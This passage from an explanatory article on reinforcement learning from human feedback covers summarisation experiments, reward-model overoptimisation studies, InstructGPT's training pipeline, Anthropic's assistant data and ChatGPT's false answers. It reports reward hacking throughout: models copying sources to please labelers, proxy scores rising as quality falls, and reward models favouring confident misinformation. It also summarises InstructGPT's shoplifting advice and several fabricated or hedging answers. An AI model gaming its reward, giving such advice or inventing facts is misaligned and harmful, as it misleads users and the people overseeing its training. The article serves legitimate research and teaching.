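They also give a formula for the best possible result of this training, in which the probability of a summary is proportional to π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reference model could write only two summaries, equally likely and scoring 1.2 and 0.2. The ideal trained model would write the higher-scoring one 73 per cent of the time with β at 1, 88 per cent with β at 0.5, and almost always with β at 0.1. The formula reweights texts the reference model could already produce, so a text that was very unlikely at the start needs a very high score to become common.

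Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the output, since the model would otherwise tend to settle on one kind of high-scoring text. It also keeps the output close to the texts the reward model learned from, where its scores are most reliable. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on style, the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labelers were asked to judge only style. Without the penalty, a model they trained to write cheerful continuations of stories produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

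In one training run, a programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but with the penalty reversed too, the text stayed fluent. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

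### Models that learned to copy

A little feedback was enough for simple matters of style. After training with 5,000 comparisons, the model produced continuations that labelers preferred to the original model's 88 per cent of the time when judging cheerfulness and 86 per cent when judging vivid description.

The summarization models were trained on up to 60,000 human judgements. Labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time on Reddit and 84 per cent on news. Ziegler and colleagues call this result worrying, and found that the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit and 98 per cent on news. Labelers slightly preferred summaries that simply copied the source's first three sentences, choosing them over the model's 55 per cent of the time on Reddit and 60 per cent on news.

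Copying was an easy way to satisfy labelers who were checking accuracy. Their instructions told them to mark down information that was not in the source, but did not mention copying. The researchers themselves checked 30 summaries from each dataset for statements that the source did not support:

| Model | Accurate Reddit summaries (of 30) | Accurate news summaries (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6 | 6 |
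| Fine-tuned on human-written summaries | 8 | 19 |
| Fine-tuned, then trained on feedback | 11 | 20 |
| Trained on feedback only | 26 | 29 |

The fine-tuned models paraphrased more, but they often swapped names or wrongly combined sentences. So the labelers had some reason to prefer copied text, and the model that copied most was also the most truthful.

Accuracy does not explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers checked mainly for copying, because that is quick, and that quality control failed to catch this. There is some evidence that the model chose what to copy. It used the post's first three words to begin 28.3 per cent of its Reddit summaries, but only 0.2 per cent when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "hey". But the original model also skipped these openings, so the reward model may have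 learned little more than to favour copying.

The copying was mainly the fault of the grading. Next-token training gave the model some tendency to copy, and the labelers' choices reinforced it. Judging summaries was also hard, even for careful judges. When two of the researchers each picked the best of four summaries, they agreed about 60 per cent of the time, while guessing would have produced 25 per cent agreement.

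### Better than the reference summaries

Stiennon and colleagues changed how they collected judgements. They sent comparisons to labelers in large batches, which left time to check quality, and gave them detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. On a sample of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent). The team released 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries.

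Summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback beat the Reddit authors' own summaries in 61 per cent of comparisons. A model ten times larger, fine-tuned only to imitate the Reddit authors' summaries, did so in 43 per cent. Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality. They gave a 7 to 45 per cent of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, compared with 20 per cent for a fine-tuned model of the same size and 23 per cent for the Reddit authors.

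Part of this gain came from the models learning to write longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. After an adjustment for length, labelers still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the reference summaries about 65 per cent of the time, roughly five points less than before. Length explained about a third of its advantage over the fine-tuned model.

The comparison also favours the feedback models because they were trained using thousands of hours of labelers' work, and the team could not afford to put the same effort into collecting better summaries for the other models to imitate. The evaluation also relied on the team's own labelers. Ziegler and colleagues had warned that using the same people for training and testing shows that a model has learned to please them, but not that their judgements capture what matters. The labelers' high agreement with researchers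 makes this less of a concern than it was in 2019.

The reward model had learned more than a preference for long or copied text. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model preferred the original version 97.2 per cent of the time. When labelers made small edits to improve summaries, it preferred the edited version 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 84.1 per cent for a separate group of people. But when the edit made the summary shorter, these figures fell to 62.6 per cent for the model and 76.4 per cent for people.

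The older automatic measure, ROUGE, counts overlap with a reference summary. It agreed with labelers about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from the fine-tuned models, but only about 50 per cent, no better than chance, on those from the feedback models.

### When the score rises and the summaries get worse

A reward model only estimates what people prefer, and optimisation tends to exploit its mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training several models against an early reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and having labelers compare their summaries with the reference summaries. At first the summaries improved. With more optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains, but people liked the summaries less, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. Many summaries from the most heavily optimised model ended with nearly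 the same rude plea for help changing a "policy".

Measuring this effect precisely would take a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Then they optimised against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

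They did this by reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, and by best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model's parameters. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 answers and 10 for 60,000.

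These curves fitted the gain in gold score:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the weight of the KL penalty. In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly that rate falls. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning curve, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues note that the second formula probably fails very near the start, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

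Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Random error in the proxy would not by itself explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both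 normally distributed and equally variable, the gold score would keep rising, on average by half as much as the proxy score.

The gold model stands in for people, so the experiment leaves out cases where people choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. This makes the smaller experiment with real labelers important evidence that the rise and fall is not just caused by the artificial set-up. The same rise and fall occurs with methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods' results, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

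### How far to optimise

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the best achievable score depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified theory, the gain from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}.

The limit is set by whichever is smaller, the divergence K or log M, where M is the number of comparisons. If K is much less than log M, more optimisation would still help. If K is much greater, the model may exploit the proxy's errors. K should therefore grow with log M, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more units of divergence.

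Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak scores. Over that range M rises by a factor of 500, but √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. The slow growth is more certain than the exact formula, because plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when the labels contained noise. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

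Collecting fresh comparisons as the model changes also helps. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the gold score. By this formula, going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. This fits a later finding by Wolf and colleagues, reported in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

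Choosing answers by a proxy reward does not always make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant has the wrong values but ranks every answer correctly, so using it to choose the best of n answers does no harm. The same paper describes theoretical results by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which quality may also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline before improving.

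Staying close to the reference model does not guarantee safety either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the result depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. If these errors are rare enough ("light-tailed"), weakening the KL penalty can make the ideal model's true performance arbitrarily high. If they are more common ("heavy-tailed"), a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured appeared to be light-tailed.

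*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model that got worse very early in training. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The recorded KL divergence was still below 0.01. This test was small, but the fully trained model was also much less accurate on a set of 320 questions than it had been before training. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

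### One score for a whole text

An early objection to the summarisation work was that a single score for a whole text leaves out information that people could easily give. If a summary refers to "Sydney, the capital of Australia", the mistake is in one word, and a reader can point to it. If labelers can only reject the whole summary, the reward model has to learn why it was rejected, and reinforcement learning then has to find which tokens to change. It might be simpler to let people mark the wrong word and train the language model directly to make that word less probable.

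The swapped-roles test partly answers this, because it showed that the reward model had become sensitive to small but important details by learning from whole-summary choices, presumably because errors in those details had counted against enough summaries. But a model can score a worse text lower without locating the fault. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, gave standard reward models only the first half of two responses and found that they picked the better one 48 to 60 per cent of the time, mostly close to chance. Ordinary training uses only the score at the final token, so it does nothing to make the earlier scores meaningful.

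Nikulkov added loss terms that train the score at each token to predict the final score. The best result on half-responses rose to 88.9 per cent, without new labels. When a list of Fibonacci numbers contained 10 instead of 8, the score dropped sharply at the wrong number. So whole-text judgements contain more information about individual tokens than the usual method extracts.

Direct labels may still contain more information. On a test of finding mistakes in mathematical reasoning, Nikulkov's model scored 44.9, while a model trained on labels for each step scored 78.3. The second model was also nine times larger, so the labels may not account for the whole gap.

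In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested the objection's main claim by comparing rewards for whole texts with rewards for parts of them. They first trained GPT-2 to avoid toxic language, using an existing toxicity detector as the reward model. One version received a single reward for the whole text, and the other received a reward after each sentence, based on how much that sentence changed the toxicity. The average worst-case toxicity score fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. The version trained with sentence rewards also learned faster and wrote more fluently.

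Wu and colleagues asked people to mark the errors in answers to factual questions. Two people rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false statement. The researchers therefore rewarded factual accuracy for each sentence and relevance for each part of a sentence. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing four answers, and people agreed more often about specific errors than about which answer was better. The resulting models made fewer errors in every category than models trained on preferences between whole answers. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had already suggested asking labelers to describe or correct a summary's problems, because people might agree on those more easily.

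Wu and colleagues still used one reward that scored the whole answer for completeness. A summary that omits the main point may have no wrong word to mark, and the same is true of a story with a weak ending. Labels on single tokens could not replace whole-text scores for faults like these, although the objection is right that whole-text scores waste information about local errors.

Fine-grained labels are also scarce because most preference datasets compare whole responses, as *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) notes. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) learns a score for each sentence from these whole-response preferences. *Text2Grad* (2025) has GPT-4o mark good and bad phrases, which gives about 30 per cent of tokens their own reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses human feedback to mark a coding agent's work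 on each complete user request as positive, neutral or negative.

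## InstructGPT: human judgement applied to open-ended requests

Labelers who judged summaries could check them against the source text. The requests people sent to GPT-3 were far more varied, and many came with nothing to check an answer against. Ouyang and colleagues used nearly the same method on those requests to build InstructGPT.

### The requests and the labelers

Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where OpenAI's customers could try its models. OpenAI notified them there that it might train on what they typed. Labelers sorted the reward model's prompts by purpose. Nearly 46 per cent asked for a new piece of text, such as a story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. Another 11 per cent asked for ideas. Classification and question answering, which made up much of the FLAN and T0 data, accounted for only about 18 per cent.

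Customers had rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so the labelers had to invent the first ones. They made up arbitrary tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote prompts for the uses people had described when applying for access. OpenAI trained a first InstructGPT model on answers to these prompts and released it for testing in early 2021. The custom

 prompts in the later datasets were sent to this early version.

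OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do the labeling through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, choosing those who did well on a screening test. Candidates had to flag sensitive text, rank answers and write replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own. Of the 19 labelers who later answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. More than 96 per cent of the data was in English.

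### Demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning

Each of the three training stages had its own set of prompts:

| Stage | Prompts written by labelers | Prompts from customers | Total | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | A demonstration |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of 4 to 9 outputs |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

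A demonstration is an answer written by a person for the model to imitate. Most were short, and half of those for labeler-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations for 16 passes. After the first pass, its loss on held-out demonstrations rose, but people's ratings of its answers kept improving, much as Zhou and colleagues later found with LIMA. The researchers therefore chose the final version using the reward model's scores rather than the loss.

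For the second stage, a labeler ranked between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. Ranking K outputs gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The reward model learned from these pairs with the same pairwise loss as in the summarisation work. When the researchers first shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each output appeared in as many as eight pairs. They fixed this by processing all of a prompt's pairs in one step and averaging the loss over them. This also took less computation, since the model processed each output only once.

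The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the language model it helped train had 175 billion. A larger reward model might predict the rankings better, but its training was unstable and it took much more compute to run. The researchers shifted the reward model's scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0.

Reinforcement learning proceeds in episodes. In a game, one episode may contain thousands of moves, but for InstructGPT an episode was one prompt, one response and one score. In the bear example, the model receives the prompt and writes a story of up to 1,000 tokens. The reward model processes the prompt and story together and returns a single number, say 0.8. The KL penalty, with β at 0.02, lowers this score if the story is more probable under the model being trained than under the supervised model. A story in which the bear never goes home loses points only if the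 reward model has learned to penalize such omissions.

This design leaves out everything that happens after the first response. For example, OpenAI told labelers to count a clarifying question as helpful when an instruction was too confusing to follow. In training, nobody answered the question, so the reward model could score only how suitable it looked as a reply. An episode also ended before anyone ran a program or sent a letter the model had written.

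The researchers ran 256,000 episodes on the 31,000 prompts, about eight for each, with the reward model scoring every response. They used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much a single update can change the model's probabilities. The main version of InstructGPT added some ordinary pretraining to each update. Ouyang and colleagues call this PPO-ptx, and it maximises

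average of [r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z).

The part in square brackets is the reward with its KL penalty, as in the summarisation work, but with customers' prompts in place of posts. The last term is the log probability of z, a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, so raising it is the same as lowering the next-token loss on that passage. The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight passages of pretraining data for every episode. InstructGPT therefore kept learning to predict web pages while it learned to produce responses that scored well.

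### The labeling form

The form had two parts. In the first, the labeler rated each output's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it. One was whether the output "fails to follow the correct instruction / task". Others were whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction, contained a hallucination (a false or unsupported statement presented as fact), gave harmful advice, or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. In the second, the labeler ranked all the outputs for the prompt from best to worst, with ties allowed.

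OpenAI's guidance for the final evaluation defined a helpful output as one that follows the user's intention and helps them solve their task. Labelers were to favour clear language and answers to the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded. They were to mark down rambling, repetition and invented context, such as an email reply that made up a day when the writer was free. For borderline cases, the guidance told labelers to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

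The form therefore recorded whether an output had failed at the task, but the reward model's loss used only the ranking. The answers to the yes-or-no questions were used to evaluate the finished models.

### A ranking of two failures still has a winner

One of the labelers' prompts contains a news report on American unemployment in September 2020. It instructs the model to give one positive and one negative trend in the job market, each as a bullet point with a dash, a capital letter and a full stop. GPT-3 continued the news report, adding several unemployment figures and a quotation from an economist that are not in the original. InstructGPT wrote two bullet points in the requested format. But for the positive trend, it wrote that recent job gains had been greater than in earlier months, when according to the report they had slowed.

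Neither output did what the prompt asked. A labeler who had to rank the two would almost certainly put InstructGPT's first, and with good reason, since it attempted the task and got about half of it right. The reward model would then learn that this output is better than the other one. It would not learn that a correct answer was missing. (The labeler's own demonstration for this prompt has a slip too. It gives the previous week's jobless claims as 860,000, and the passage has 866,000.)

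This information disappears because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose the reward model gives two failed answers scores of −1 and −3, and the labeler preferred the first. The difference is 2, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Two excellent answers with scores of 3 and 1 give the same probability and loss. Setting the demonstrations' average score to 0 does not solve the problem, because that average is taken over all prompts. A response can score above 0 without completing the task in its own prompt.

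The problem is less severe than it appears from a single pair of outputs. Labelers saw at least four outputs for each prompt, and one that did the task would usually rank above those that didn't. Over thousands of prompts, the reward model could learn to give higher scores to outputs that did the task. Labelers could also mark two useless answers as tied, and the researchers left ties out of the training data. Preferences are least reliable for judging completion on hard requests, where all the outputs fail and the labeler can only pick the one that looks best.

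### What labelers preferred

For the main evaluation, labelers compared the models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. GPT-3 did better when a few worked examples preceded the request, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71 per cent of the time. Two researchers had each spent an hour looking for the most effective examples, and they used the set that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score. Labelers even preferred an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

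These prompts may have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for one of its earlier versions. But the results were much the same on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

Answers to the form's yes-or-no questions show more specific differences. On closed-domain tasks, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models made something up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. They also kept to explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3 and missed the task altogether less often. Their performance still dropped when an instruction combined several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

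A model whose outputs people prefer is not always more accurate. Ouyang and colleagues also had people rate answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. The larger InstructGPT models gave true and informative answers more often than GPT-3, but the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. Labelers had preferred this small model's outputs to those of a model more than a hundred times larger.

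The researchers also fine-tuned the full-sized GPT-3 on the FLAN data and, separately, on the T0 data. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 version 79 per cent. In overall quality, both versions did about as well as GPT-3 prompted with good worked examples, and slightly worse than the model trained only on demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to how few customers' prompts resemble a labelled dataset, and partly to the limited variety of such datasets. The comparison used the kind of request InstructGPT had been trained for, just as the FLAN researchers had tested their model on tasks with stored answers. It shows that skill at tasks with stored answers carries over only partly to open-ended requests.

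Labelers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. New labelers, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time and preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original labelers did. The researchers also divided the original labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four of them at a time. The models predicted preferences with 72.4 per cent accuracy for the groups used in training and 69.6 per cent for the group left out. InstructGPT had therefore learned more than the tastes of 40 individuals. But the new labelers came from the same two suppliers and judged outputs under the same conditions, so comparing them with the original labelers could not reveal mistakes that both would overlook.

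### Lower scores on older tests

Training on customers' requests made the model worse at some tasks with stored answers, an effect Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". The table gives the 175-billion-parameter models' scores when the prompt contained no worked examples. SQuADv2 and DROP are reading tests scored by overlap with the reference answer, and many DROP questions require counting or arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage.

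| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Adding pretraining text recovered most of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and translation, and all of it on HellaSwag, but very little on DROP. Most of the decline on DROP also appears in the model fine-tuned only on demonstrations, so the reward model cannot be the main cause.

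Some of the apparent loss of ability may be a change in how the models phrased their answers. A correct answer in a full sentence overlaps less with a two-word reference answer, and worked examples in the prompt show the model which form to use. With such examples, the demonstrations-only model scored 35.9 on DROP, compared with 35.3 for GPT-3. PPO-ptx scored 33.3 on DROP and matched GPT-3 at about 70 on SQuADv2. Phrasing cannot be the whole explanation, because plain PPO remained far behind on both tests even with examples.

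The researchers also tried a seemingly simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty, which likewise keeps the model close to an earlier one. They tested penalties up to 100 times the normal size on the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered. The penalty is calculated only on responses to customers' prompts, which probably explains why it did little to protect performance on other kinds of text.

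Adding pretraining text can itself bring back unwanted behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues mention this risk, and their automatic scores on TruthfulQA are consistent with it. With plain questions, the full-sized model's answers were scored as true 75.5 per cent of the time after PPO and 71.2 per cent after PPO-ptx, and PPO-ptx also scored lower with the two other prompts. However, these automatic scores are not very reliable, and the researchers acknowledge that the scores exaggerated the gains from PPO.

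### What the labelers could not see

The labelers could not ask customers what they wanted, so they had to infer the intention from the prompt, and they skipped the prompt if the task was very unclear. They marked about 8 per cent of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. They also did not know where an output would be used, and the same answer to the same prompt might suit a novelist but not a bank's website. For a while the researchers asked labelers whether each output was potentially harmful, but they dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text.

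Usually only one labeler judged each comparison, to save money. Labelers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, so a second labeler would have chosen differently in roughly a quarter of cases. The researchers could not tell a mistake from a real difference in taste with only one judgement.

Facts were also hard to check. In a closed-domain task, a labeler could compare the output with the passage in the prompt, and the reported hallucination rates cover only these tasks. For a question about medicine or tax law, the labeler had to know the answer or find it. OpenAI told labelers to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, which reduced uninformed judgements but also left the reward model with less guidance on difficult subjects.

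InstructGPT could not fulfil some requests. For example, OpenAI's list of realistic sample prompts includes an instruction to look up "cowboy" on Google and give the results. InstructGPT could not search the web, so the best it could do was say so, even though a plausible, made-up list of results would have looked more like a finished task.

OpenAI also changed the labelers' priorities during the project. It told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases for the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues describe the evaluation priorities as what they really cared about. They had prioritized helpfulness in training because the alternative required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse. One result is that InstructGPT usually complied with harmful requests. When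 asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

The change makes the 85 per cent result somewhat more impressive, because labelers preferred InstructGPT under a stricter standard than the one used in its training. It also means the reward model was trained on judgements in which a helpful answer could be ranked above a more truthful one.

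### Socks and a pumpkin

Ouyang and colleagues give two examples of simple mistakes, again using prompts they had picked to show the problem. One prompt was a question about why it is important to eat socks after meditating. InstructGPT's response did not question whether anyone should eat socks, and instead stated that there was no clear answer but many theories. According to the response, some experts believe that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, and others think it fuels the body after a demanding activity, though no hard scientific evidence supports these theories.

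The other prompt was a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT's answer was that nobody could predict the outcome accurately, because it depended on the size of the cannonball, the material of the pumpkin and several other factors. The answer also listed possible outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The researchers point out that the pumpkin would very likely be blown apart. GPT-3's answer was worse, since it included the claim that pumpkins are strong magnets.

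The InstructGPT researchers suspected that the pumpkin answer arose partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. Labelers may therefore have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model learned to do the same. The researchers suspected that the socks answer arose because few training prompts contained a false premise. They thought both problems would shrink considerably if people deliberately searched for prompts that caused them and added these to the training data.

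Nobody tested these explanations. The socks answer also fits the first one, since it opens with a hedge and ends by leaving the decision to the user. For the final evaluation, OpenAI gave labelers guidance on a very similar case, a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail. They were to prefer an answer that rejected the premise over one that said the reason was "not totally clear". If the labelers who produced the training data had no such rule, they could easily have ranked a cautious list of theories above a blunt correction.

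### Crowdworkers who judged their own requests

A month after the InstructGPT paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, described an assistant judged by the people using it. Crowdworkers talked with a 52-billion-parameter model about any text-based task they liked. At each turn the model offered two replies, and the crowdworker continued the conversation from the more helpful and honest one. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness. Anthropic also trained for harmlessness in this way, which OpenAI had not done. In separate conversations, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so that the reward model could learn which replies to score lower.

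A crowdworker who has written a request knows what it means and can ask a follow-up question if the reply is unsatisfactory, so they don't have to guess the intention behind it, as OpenAI's labelers did. But the crowdworkers were still paid to think of requests, and most of them probably didn't need the letters or programs they asked for.

Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. They chose which crowdworkers to keep by the quality of their writing, without checking their judgements of the replies. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63 per cent of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with OpenAI's projects. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because the researchers, like OpenAI's labelers, were judging replies to other people's requests. The figure does not distinguish legitimate disagreement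 from careless judging.

Someone who knows what they asked for may still not know whether the answer is true. Anthropic told the crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking on them.

The reward model inherited this weakness. Bai and colleagues tested it on pairs of replies that Anthropic's researchers had written by hand, and it picked the better one 86 per cent of the time. It was confidently wrong on three pairs, each of which contained one reply that admitted ignorance and another that was thorough, well written and misleading. In the worst case, the user asks how American presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests using Google. In the other, it claims to have done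 a Google search, then gives the total number of electors as 270 (it is 538) and the number needed to win as at least 250 (it is 270). The reward model strongly preferred the second reply. It had been trained only on text written by models, which may partly explain these errors.

Anthropic also gave its assistant some of the prompts from the InstructGPT paper. On the question about socks, the assistant told the user that they must have misunderstood and that eating socks after meditating is not important. It then said this was an internet meme in which people post pictures of themselves eating socks to mock new-age spirituality, an explanation it appears to have made up. On the unemployment prompt, it copied two accurate sentences from the passage but left the dash off one of them. Its answer was more truthful than InstructGPT's but followed the format less closely.

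These comparisons are not entirely fair to InstructGPT, because OpenAI had chosen some of the prompts to show InstructGPT's mistakes. For each prompt, Bai and colleagues generated 17 replies and published the one that their reward model ranked in the middle. Crowdworkers who ask a trick question know that it is one, which might explain why Anthropic's assistant rejected the premise about socks, but the two projects differed in too many other ways to be sure.

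### Which released models used reinforcement learning

On 27 January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* announced that InstructGPT models had become the default on the company's API, the service through which developers use its models. According to a footnote, the released models had learned from the same human feedback as those in the InstructGPT paper, but through a "slightly different training method".

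OpenAI later published an index of its models for researchers. According to the index, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with a method called FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. The index listed the earlier text-davinci-001 under the same method. Only text-davinci-003 used PPO with a reward model. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account of text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. A reader cited the index in reply to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong that corrected an earlier claim that text-davinci-002 was a product of RLHF.

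The win rates of 85 and 71 per cent come from research models trained with PPO-ptx. But for much of 2022, the main InstructGPT models on sale were trained to follow instructions by imitating good answers, with the same next-token loss as FLAN.

In FeedME, labelers give an output a 7 on its own merits rather than by comparing it with others, so if every output for a prompt is bad, they can reject them all and none enters the training data. But a model that only imitates the best outputs never learns directly from the bad ones, whereas PPO makes low-scoring responses less likely. With either method, labelers judge the text of the answer, so an answer that only appears to complete the task can still receive a 7.

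## ChatGPT's false answers and why training did not remove them

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, its announcement listed the model's known faults (OpenAI, 2022). The first was that it "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". One of the sample conversations on the same page contains such an answer. A user pasted in code in the language Go and wrote that an error never surfaced. ChatGPT replied that the code might hang because it never closed a channel, which parts of a program use to pass messages, and supplied a line to close it. But the pasted code already closed the channel. ChatGPT's line also misspelled the channel's name, so the program would not have compiled. Even with the name corrected, closing the channel twice would crash the program.

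OpenAI had trained ChatGPT much as it trained InstructGPT, starting from a newer model in the GPT-3.5 series. The main change was in the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant with suggestions from a model, and OpenAI mixed these with InstructGPT's data. To train the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between trainers and the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, sampled alternatives and had trainers rank them.

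ChatGPT was better than InstructGPT at rejecting false premises. When a user asked about the time Columbus came to the US in 2015, InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT replied that he died in 1506, then described how he might react to skyscrapers and smartphones. InstructGPT had already made things up about half as often as GPT-3 when working from a supplied text. But ChatGPT still produced many false answers, and OpenAI gave three reasons why they were hard to remove.

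### Truth, caution and what the demonstrator knows

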